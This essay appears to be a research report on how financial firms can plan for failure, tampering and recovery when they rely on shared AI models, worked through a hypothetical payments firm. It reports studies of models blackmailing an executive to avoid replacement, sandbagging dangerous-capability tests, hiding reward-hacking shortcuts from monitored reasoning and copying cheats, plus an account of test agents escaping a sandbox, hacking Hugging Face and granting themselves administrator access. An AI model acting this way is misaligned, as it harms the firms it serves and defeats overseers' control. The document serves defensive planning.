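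A model may also behave well because it expects to be observed. Mowshowitz quotes Argon's reasoning for deciding not to tamper with a piece of software: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This could be a joke, a sound grasp of consequences, or a sign that Argon behaved well because it expected researchers to be reading. Only the last reading would worry a firm, and we can't tell from a single passage which is right.

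Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to get less monitoring. A firm that set a model's permissions based on such a test could give it too much access.

Auditors make surprise visits partly because staff who know the date can have the books in order for the day. A model that recognises a test can likewise behave well just for the test. An integrator has an advantage over a developer here because it can hide test cases among real ones. If Millrace added a few invented payments to the daily 3,000, in the same format and through the same account, the model would have far fewer clues that it was being tested than in a laboratory scenario.

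### An insider-risk measure tried on AI agents

Reporting hotlines have a rough equivalent for AI agents. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez adapted measures against dishonest or disgruntled employees and tested them on 10 models, collecting 66,600 samples. The tests used a blackmail scenario from earlier research at Anthropic, in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair.

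Gomez drew on two ideas about human offenders. The critical pathway model describes how stress, such as the threat of dismissal, can push a vulnerable employee towards harming the organisation. Situational crime prevention instead involves changing the circumstances to make the offence harder or less tempting. Both suggest giving someone under pressure an acceptable way out.

Without countermeasures, the models used blackmail in 38.73% of samples on average. Gomez then gave them an escalation channel under outside control, which guaranteed a pause and an independent review if a model raised a concern, and the rate fell to 1.21%. Adding compliance bulletins by email lowered it to 0.85%. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, also misused the information when they faced no threat and no conflict with their goals, so pressure does not explain all of the behaviour.

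This is probably the best experimental evidence for the skeptic in this area. A measure familiar to human resources departments reduced a serious kind of misconduct by about 97%, at very little cost. Millrace could copy it by giving its model a way to tell the duty manager that it cannot finish a task within its permissions. That might also help in situations like Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, where most tasks had no legitimate solution.

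But the escalation channel, unlike a spending limit, works only if the model chooses to use it. A model whose goals an independent reviewer would reject has no reason to ask for a review. The experiment also used only one scenario and models that are now more than a year old, and a prominent reporting channel beside a tempting secret might make a model suspect a test. A firm would do well to add such a channel, but that would not justify loosening any hard limit.

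### Low rates across many uses

A skeptic can fairly call the 2026 results good news. The newest models rarely misbehaved, even in situations designed to provoke them, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Most office work does not combine impossible tasks with easy opportunities to misbehave, so the rate in ordinary use could be far below 3.1%.

However, opportunities to abuse access are more common than one might hope. Anthropic's weakened sandbox was artificial, but a model deployed at a firm could come across the kind of badly stored passwords and excessive access that the CBEST tests found, unless the firm had already fixed them.

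There is also reason to be cautious about the improvement. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally included a model's written reasoning when penalizing it for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have seen a large improvement. There is no evidence that this explains the Mythos results, which measured actions rather than admissions. Even if the improvement is entirely real, a rate that fell so far between versions may rise again with the next one, and an integrator has to accept or refuse each new version.

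A model can also do harm without malice. One that uses a stray password may have no aim beyond finishing its task, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well in an evaluation. Using the password can still be deliberate subversion, and its owner suffers the same loss either way. This weakens the skeptic's suggestion that firms can ignore the problem until someone finds a scheming model. It also weakens the more alarming interpretations of the test results, because a model that oversteps to finish a job has no particular reason to hide afterwards or wait until it could do the most damage.

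Even a low rate of abuse can produce many incidents when a model acts often. Suppose Millrace's model wrongly releases one payment in 10,000 on purpose. It reviews about 1.1 million payments a year, so it would do this about 110 times. Because each release is capped at £1,000, the yearly loss could not exceed about £110,000. Millrace might well accept that loss, and a skeptic would be right to say that the cap had worked.

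In code maintenance, by contrast, suppose the model meets 200 tasks a year that it cannot finish within its permissions, and exceeds them in 3.1% of those tasks. We would then expect about six violations a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.969²⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Most would probably be harmless. But the £1,000 cap does not apply to software passwords, and misuse of one that opens the payout system could cost more than all the fraud-review errors together.

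Millrace cannot tell from either body of evidence whether its yearly chance of a very large loss is above or below the 1% break-even figure. The fraud survey measures losses but not how often employees steal, and the tests of how often models misbehave do not measure the losses that would result. Millrace can still work out the most it could lose through each of the model's permissions. It already knows this figure for fraud review, in pounds a day, but nobody has calculated it yet for code maintenance.

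## Whether failures stay separate when firms share a model

Millrace's plan for losing its AI model relies on other organisations. It needs a second developer with room for a new customer, banks that can still send their records, and a cloud provider that is still running. Most continuity plans similarly assume that when one firm, supplier or safeguard fails, most of the others will be working. That assumption is reasonable for a burst pipe or a dishonest clerk, but less so for a fault in a model that hundreds of firms use.

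Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards or firms fail at once for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with developing the methods for handling them, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975.

### Three checks that each miss one error in ten

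Suppose a harmful payment has to get past three checks, and each check misses 10% of such payments. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given harmful payment is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

The beta-factor method allows for a shared cause. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the analyst attributes a share β of each component's failures to the common cause and the rest to chance. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the method assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. For three checks that each miss with probability q, this gives approximately

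P(all three miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the chance that all three checks miss is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. That is eleven times the figure for independent checks, even though each check is as good as before. Nearly all of it is the 0.01 from the shared cause, which stays the same however many checks the firm adds.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 1% of misses share a cause | All miss, if 10% of misses share a cause |
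|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

A fourth check reduces the risk by 90% if the misses are independent, but by only about 6% if a tenth of the misses share a cause. In the second case, the firm would do better to look for the shared cause. Halving the share of misses with a common cause (β) to 5% would lower the risk with three checks to about 0.6%.

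The formula is crude, because real common causes often disable only some components. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate one for pumps and valves from decades of operating records, but AI safeguards have no comparable history. Testing each check separately measures only q, so the firm has to send the same test payments through all three and count how many get past every one. The result would still apply only to ordinary errors, because an adversary who knew of a shared blind spot would target it every time.

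### A thousand firms and standby capacity for thirty

The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an essential service on an AI model, and each has a 1% chance of losing that service in any year. Together they have enough standby capacity, such as spare staff and second suppliers, to cover 30 firms.

If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail in a year, give or take 3, and the chance that more than 30 fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. Thirty places therefore seem more than enough, and a finance director might reasonably ask why the industry pays for so many.

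Suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and a fault in it is the only thing that can stop them. Each firm still has a 1% chance of failure, and the average is still 10 failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no firm fails, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail, leaving 970 without a standby.

| | Failures independent | A tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
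| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a given year | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average number of firms per year left without standby | Practically zero | About 1 | 9.7 |

No firm could tell from its own records which column it was in, because in every column a ten-year loss history, like the one in the Basel capital formula, has a 90% chance of being blank. Buying more of the same cover would help little, since doubling the standby to 60 places would still leave 940 firms without a place.

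### The CrowdStrike outage

A smaller version of the failure in the last column happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on the computers of many large organisations, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes. Many of the machines that had already crashed could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

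The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker. Many customers had a relevant control, because CrowdStrike let them stay a version or two behind so that others would run into problems first. But that setting covered new releases of the software, and the faulty file was a different kind of update that went to everyone. A firm could have followed good practice on updates and still had its computers crash that morning.

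The developer of a hosted AI model can also change it for many customers at once. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority co-chair, discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. They identified these dependencies as a potential source of correlated risk. An integrator that can stay on one version of a model while it tests the next has some protection, provided the arrangement covers every kind of change the developer can make.

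The outage also offers some support for ordinary planning, because firms hit by the same update recovered at different speeds. Delta Air Lines took days longer than its main American rivals.

### Errors that separate builders have in common

One way to avoid common causes of failure is to have different people build each safeguard. Software engineers once had high hopes for one such method, N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

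Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version then went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in a published reply that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was limited to the one problem they had set.

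People who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 5% of inputs are tricky, and each version gets a fifth of those wrong and everything else right. Each version then fails 1% of the time. Two independent versions would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but these two fail together on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%, twenty times as often. A second version is still worth having, since 0.2% is much better than 1%, but it helps far less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

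Language models may have more in common than those 27 programs did, because developers often train them on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

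More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to agreement on the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy. On the second, sharing both a company and a basic design added about 14 points. A firm that switches to another developer's model for its second check therefore removes some of the overlap, but probably not most of it.

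Putting 60% into the beta-factor formula would be a mistake. The figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Each of Millrace's fraud decisions is a choice between releasing a payment and holding it, so two models that are both wrong about a payment necessarily agree. Millrace needs to know how often both are wrong about the same payment.

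In a hiring experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and measured how far each model's ratings were from a human's. For models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. That figure may be too high, because a mistake by the human would look like a mistake shared by all the models.

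They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the gap is not all error. But an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low could not count on the next employer to rank them higher.

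### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The models in those studies made their mistakes separately, but agents that work together can also copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It was instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

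Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". When the record held a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, against 4% when it held only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

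Controls had mixed results. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed visible, labelled "rejected", and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. A note in the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better, as long as they came before the system had accepted anything. In a team with one cheater and no labels on submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated even after a warning.

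These results may not generalise far, because about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted one. The cheating habit also faded quickly. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the predecessor had seen no cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

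The cheating spread through a record that the agents shared. This is the most important detail for continuity planning, because agents at competing firms do not normally read each other's work. The experiments are therefore better evidence that several agents in one firm could fail together than that 1,000 firms could. At Millrace, this is most likely in code maintenance, where every change an engineer approves becomes part of the code the model reads next time. If a tired engineer approves one improper shortcut, it may serve as a precedent for others.

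### Shared error and coordinated action

Models make a shared error when they do the same wrong thing for the same reason, without taking account of one another. They coordinate when each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, one agent might propose a harmful change because it expects another to approve it.

The evidence from Knight and Leveson and from Kim and colleagues concerns shared error. Vaid's agents imitated each other's work but showed no sign of a common plan. They cheated about as often whether or not the cheater sent a message recommending its approach to the team (53 of 84 with the message, 54 of 84 without). None of these studies shows models coordinating against the people they work for. Vaid notes that other researchers have begun to examine collusion between agents, so better evidence either way may soon be available.

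Coordination between models would be worse than a shared error, mainly because of timing. A shared error appears whenever something triggers it, which may be when firms have standby capacity to spare, and many firms then report the same symptom, which helps them find the cause. Models acting together could wait until standby capacity was most stretched. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, since they could reach the same decision from the same information. This worry is reasonable but speculative.

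In the example of the 1,000 firms, though, 970 have no standby whether the cause is a bad update or a conspiracy. Firms therefore have reason to plan for joint failure even if no model is hostile, and a skeptic can accept this without conceding anything about deliberate subversion. Joint failure is still a problem for the claim that ordinary controls are enough, because many firms' ordinary plans do not cover it.

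### How far more suppliers would help

The skeptic's natural answer is to diversify suppliers and decentralise, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that policy should prevent extreme concentration.

British financial firms already rely heavily on a few suppliers, and this reliance may be rising. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms listed, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the same shares at 44% and 73%. The trend is uncertain because, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes, the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and most of the detailed 2026 findings come from 105 firms.

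There are also signs that firms are diversifying, as skeptics hope. Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature* reports that OpenAI's technology was behind a third of AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks, compared with half of them a year earlier. In a worldwide survey of financial firms, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 76% used OpenAI and 57% used Google, so at least 33% must have used both. Using both is a safeguard only if one can take over the other's work. A bank that writes software with one model and answers customers with another depends on both.

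Suppose the 1,000 firms divide evenly among three developers whose models fail independently, each with a 1% chance a year. A failure in any given year is then about three times as likely, but each one stops about 333 firms instead of 1,000. Standby capacity for 30 firms still leaves about 300 without cover. The industry would need at least 34 developers of equal size for that capacity to cover one developer's failure, and nothing like that market exists.

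Diversification can still help if the remaining developers take on the firms left without a model. With three developers, the other two would each have to serve 50% more customers almost overnight. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium raised the concern that concentrated computing capacity could limit how firms respond to such a disruption. Standby contracts like Millrace's are also less safe than they look individually, because many firms may need the same developer at once. If 300 firms have contracts with the same second developer, and it can add 30 customers a month, the last firm will wait ten months. Millrace's estimate of 30 days holds only if it is near the front of the queue.

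Firms may also overestimate how easily they can leave a provider. In a survey by the software company Red Hat, 67% of British companies had an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted access, but 43% of those still expected a moderate to significant impact, according to ITPro's *UK firms accelerate ‘sovereign AI’ plans*. ITPro's *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* reports that only 11% of organisations surveyed by the hosting company Leaseweb could leave their largest provider within three weeks. Both companies sell alternatives to the big providers, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. But a survey by British regulators also suggests that leaving is difficult. According to Lewis Silkin, firms rated many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan.

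A harder problem for the skeptic is that separate suppliers may depend on the same things. Garvey and colleagues found that three cloud providers served more than 80% of financial firms, so a firm's two AI developers may both run in the same data centres. Participants at the Canadian workshop that OSFI co-hosted also pointed to "nth party" dependencies, meaning the suppliers of a firm's suppliers. In one striking case, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. Using both models would have given a firm almost no diversity.

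Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write in the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that firms and authorities may not fully know where the most important concentrations lie. In one of the Bank of England's scenarios for AI-enabled cyberattacks, large firms improve their own defences considerably, and the danger to the system comes from shared suppliers, software components and services such as telecoms. For example, a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution. The Bank expects its future tests to put more weight on many firms failing at once.

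The skeptic's reply is more persuasive if diversity means different kinds of safeguard rather than models from different developers. OSFI's workshop suggested that when one agent oversees another, the two should run on different models. That is sensible, but a fixed payment cap and a trained analyst have even less in common with the agent than a rival developer's model does. The cap and the analyst can fail too, but usually for different reasons, which keeps β low. Millrace's fraud controls are good in this respect because a model, a £1,000 cap and a human analyst share few weaknesses.

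Even so, Millrace's fraud team could easily miss that the same AI model maintains the company's software, including the few lines that implement the cap. Two engineers have to approve any change that affects payouts, so the cap is independent of the model only if they would notice a change that weakened it.

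## Restoring service when the model can no longer be trusted

Some failures will get past every safeguard, so firms need a way to recover. Skeptics have a strong argument here, because regulators already require financial firms to plan for recovery. Eurofi's *Cyber resilience first lessons from DORA and emerging priorities* (2025) summarises a discussion in which an industry representative praised the EU's DORA rules for accepting that firms cannot eliminate risk. The rules therefore make recovery and continuity central, alongside prevention. But a plan written for outages may not help much if the model kept running and altered the records.

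### Four assumptions in a continuity plan

A firm's two recovery targets depend on things that most plans take for granted. The recovery time objective is useful only once somebody has noticed the failure. A firm can meet its recovery point objective, which limits how much recent data it may lose, only if it knows when the failure began and has a good copy from shortly before. It also needs a fallback that works in the meantime. A typical plan therefore makes four assumptions:

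1. Somebody notices the failure soon after it happens.
2. The firm can work out when it began.
3. A clean copy of the data and software exists from before that time.
4. The fallback does not depend on whatever failed.

Ordinary cyberattacks can already leave an organization without a usable recent backup. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026) that backups are often linked in some way to the system that controls who can log in. An intruder who takes over that system may be able to reach the backups too. A backup made after the intruder got in may contain malicious software, and the last clean one may be weeks or months old.

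### Millrace loses its model for a day

Suppose the developer's service fails at nine on a Tuesday morning. Fraud decisions stop at once, an alert goes to the duty manager, and the log shows the time of the last completed request. Millrace loses at most 15 minutes of fraud decisions. If the day's 3,000 flagged payments arrive evenly, that is about 30 decisions, which the analysts can redo. By one o'clock the analysts and customer-service staff have taken over fraud review. That night Millrace runs its older matching software, and on Wednesday morning it pays the shops as usual.

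All four assumptions hold. They would also hold if the model had stopped deliberately, since staff would do the same things. The skeptic is right that the motive makes no difference for this kind of failure.

### Millrace finds four months of false entries

Now suppose that the model never stops, but on 1 March it starts adding 50 false corrections a night to the 1,500 or so genuine ones it normally posts. Each false correction moves about £40 from one shop's balance to another's, which is below the £200 limit. The cause could be a misaligned model, an outsider who has manipulated it, or an accidental fault. The finance team's monthly check finds nothing, because the total that Millrace owes its shops has not changed. At the end of June a shopkeeper who keeps careful accounts complains, and an accountant traces the shortfall to a correction that matches nothing in the banks' records.

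By then there have been 120 nights of tampering. The ledger contains 6,000 false corrections, worth £240,000, among 180,000 genuine ones. The first assumption has failed, and the 12-hour recovery target did not help because the service never went down.

The second assumption is easier to satisfy. The model cannot alter the log, so Millrace has a full list of corrections and can check samples of them against the banks' records. If 50 of a night's 1,550 corrections are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. To find when the tampering started, staff could sample a night in the middle of the past year, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. Nine samples would narrow a year down to a single night. At two minutes a check, that is 30 hours of work, plus some extra sampling in case one sample missed the false corrections by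 chance. The method is less reliable if the model tampered only on some nights.

Finding every false correction would take much longer. At the same pace, ten people working seven-hour days would need about 89 working days to check all 186,000.

Millrace can't restore a clean ledger from any backup made since 1 March, because they all contain false entries. A copy from 28 February would be clean, if the company still had one, but it would lack the 36 million payments made since then. Millrace would have to restore that copy and rebuild four months of entries from the banks' records. If the older matching software needs two hours for each day of payments, this would take ten days of continuous running, which exceeds Millrace's impact tolerance of one business day.

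The older software is also suspect, because the same model maintains the company's code. Engineers approved each of its changes, but they were looking for mistakes rather than deliberate sabotage. A version from before the model worked on the code might not be able to read the current data.

| Assumption | One-day outage | Four months of false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices soon | Yes, within minutes | No, a shopkeeper complains after four months |
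| The firm can date the start | Yes, from the log | Probably, after about 30 hours of sampling |
| A clean earlier copy exists | Yes, at most 15 minutes old | Only if Millrace kept one from February |
| The fallback is independent | Yes | Uncertain, because the model maintained the older software |

Millrace could refund the £240,000 loss, which averages £12 for each of the 20,000 shops. A skeptic can fairly credit the £200 limit with helping to keep the loss that small. The company could do far more harm by suspending all payouts for ten days while it rebuilt the ledger. It would do better to disable the model, pay each day's new takings directly from the banks' records, and correct the old balances afterwards.

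Millrace could prepare for this quite cheaply. It could keep one ledger backup from each month for a year, store the banks' files where the model cannot change them, and have staff check a random sample of shops' balances as well as the total. These are ordinary controls, but a company that has only rehearsed for outages may not think of them.

### What trusted recovery requires

The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper from the regulator of Dubai's international financial centre, treats trusted recovery as a goal in its own right. Bryan Zhang, whose organisation helped to produce the paper, defines it in a foreword as restoring critical operations "with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records", which involves more than getting the service running again. The paper is research, not guidance or policy, and creates no new requirements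 for firms.

To regain confidence in identities, Millrace would need to know which people and programs can still act on its systems. Staff would cancel the model's passwords and any others it could have read or created. For systems, engineers would compare the installed software with the approved versions and review the model's changes again, this time looking for harm. For data, they would check the shops' bank details and the payment limits against copies the model could not access. For transaction records, they would compare the ledger with the banks' files.

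All of this evidence has to come from a source the model could not alter, such as the protected log, rather than from the model's own account of which corrections were false.

The Dubai paper also covers unfinished work. If Millrace's duty manager disables the reconciliation account halfway through the night, some corrections may have taken money from one shop without crediting the other. A quick shutdown is still the right choice when staff suspect tampering, but they then need a record of what the model was doing when it stopped.

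Firms can practise much of this in advance. SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that organisations should test their ability to recover rather than infer it from having backups. One method is clean-room restoration, in which staff restore a backup in an isolated environment, scan it and check its integrity before reconnecting anything. The scan is good at finding malicious software but would probably miss a false £40 correction, because that is a valid ledger entry. Millrace would therefore also have to compare the restored ledger with outside records.

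The main objection to trusted recovery is that it takes time. A&O Shearman argues that waiting for complete certainty can be worse than taking a sensible risk earlier, and reports that it has supported a phased return in many recoveries while investigators were still at work. It adds that a firm can sometimes provide a basic service with only 20% to 30% of its systems running. A phased return is compatible with trusted recovery if the firm starts with the parts it has the best reason to trust, but it is riskier if the cause of the trouble is still active elsewhere.

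### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI had this problem in the summer of 2026. Several of its models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their cybersecurity abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

The early warnings in the table come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, and from Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*. Most of the July dates come from a Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

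| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| Early July | An outage leads OpenAI to discover unauthorised internet access, which it shuts off |
| About 9 July | Agents begin to break out again |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
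| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in their logs |
| About 20 July | The two companies discuss the incident for the first time |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Some of these dates are uncertain. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its article had "several inaccuracies", but did not identify them. Eastland's article puts the second escape weeks after the early July outage, which does not fit an intrusion that began on 11 July. A Greek account, LiFO's *Οι AI agents της OpenAI έστησαν δικό τους φόρουμ*, puts the outage a few days before the breach. The order of events matters more here, and in both accounts OpenAI found a problem, fixed it and carried on, and then the problem came back.

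Hugging Face recovered faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weakness the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the affected credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It checked that its published software was clean, and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did all this without knowing which model had attacked it, or why. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

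Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where it would normally have needed days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Millrace would have a further reason to do so, because it could not rely on the model it suspected to investigate the incident.

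OpenAI was slower to find the cause. Its staff found the signs in their logs three weeks after the 27 June alert and at least five days after the intrusion ended. According to Reuters' sources, the company often runs several tests at once, and staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

The delay mattered because other agents were still running. Axios reports that on 19 July, while staff were tracing the escape, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, another model gave itself new administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. This is a good reason to include identities in trusted recovery, since stopping one model does not remove the access it has made possible for others.

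OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible, and barred its researchers from using it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI also paused some of its other work on models.

Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the test environment. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the commercial models that firms like Millrace use than about how a company responds when a model behaves unexpectedly.

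### Two readings of the incident

Skeptics can argue that ordinary security practice would have limited the damage. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CNBC that some of the systems the models used were "poorly configured environments" where "the front door was left open" (republished by Formosa Deportiva as *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's own monitoring tool also worked on 27 June, when its alert led staff to agents that were moving through the network by improvised means. A rule to stop a test when agents behave this way would have required the on-call staff to act. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

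Control researchers can point to early July, when OpenAI found the fault, closed it and restored the service, as a competent technical team would after an outage. But it had not removed the reason for the agents' behaviour. Eastland reports that some of their tasks were impossible without internet access, and that OpenAI had not realised this. The agents were still under pressure to finish their tasks. Unlike a faulty component, they could look for another way out, and they found one.

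Both readings are largely right. If OpenAI had found a human intruder in early July, its security team would probably have expected another attempt, changed every password the intruder could have reached and searched for other ways in. Those are ordinary measures, but OpenAI seems to have treated the agents' first escape more like a technical fault than an intrusion. The skeptic's case therefore depends on firms being willing to treat their own model as a possible intruder, which is much of what control researchers have been asking for.

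The incident also makes the third assumption look doubtful for models themselves. A firm that distrusts a new version of a model can usually return to the previous one, as it would with faulty software. But according to Axios, OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged some of the behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded models for results they got by unintended methods. Earlier versions may have learned the same habit, and an integrator cannot examine the training to find out when the habit began.

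### What US banks changed

By November 2026 several large and mid-sized American banks had tightened the controls on their own AI agents. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed banking and industry sources, reports that some banks had set up internal teams to study how the OpenAI models got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. None of the banks had suffered such an incident.

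Many of the changes are useful for recovery. According to several sources, the banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created, since these may keep running after the agent stops. Banks are also separating activity records and passwords more firmly from the agents, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. Investigators could then reconstruct an incident and work out which data it affected, which would help with the second assumption. Some banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials.

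One source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt all three. These tests check the fourth assumption if the backup process does not rely on records or software the agent could have changed. The article does not mention any bank rehearsing a recovery from months of false records.

A skeptic could describe nearly all of this as ordinary access management and continuity planning, and some of the controls existed before July. But the banks extended and tested them after seeing models get around safeguards. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. The banks' response suggests that the familiar controls were the right place to start, and that at least some banks were unsure theirs would work against a model.

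### Could one bank take over from another?

Some failures may be too severe for a firm to recover from quickly on its own. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this possibility in a speech on 30 June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. In *Agents of change*, Breeden pointed out that financial failures already have backstops. Deposit insurance, for example, lets customers get their money when a bank collapses. She asked whether cyber failures need something similar, and suggested three possibilities:

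- One institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption.
- Important firms could have to keep a completely separate system ready to take over.
- They could have to be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning from machines with nothing installed on them.

Breeden presented these as questions and did not propose rules. She was mainly concerned with cyberattacks and with disruption that affects many firms at once.

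Her example of the first option was Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 to keep banking services available during wartime blackouts. A power cut usually leaves a bank's records intact, so another bank that can read them knows how much each customer has. If the records had been tampered with for months, the second bank could take over the payments and still pay the wrong amounts. It would also need enough staff and computing capacity, which may be scarce if many banks have lost the same model.

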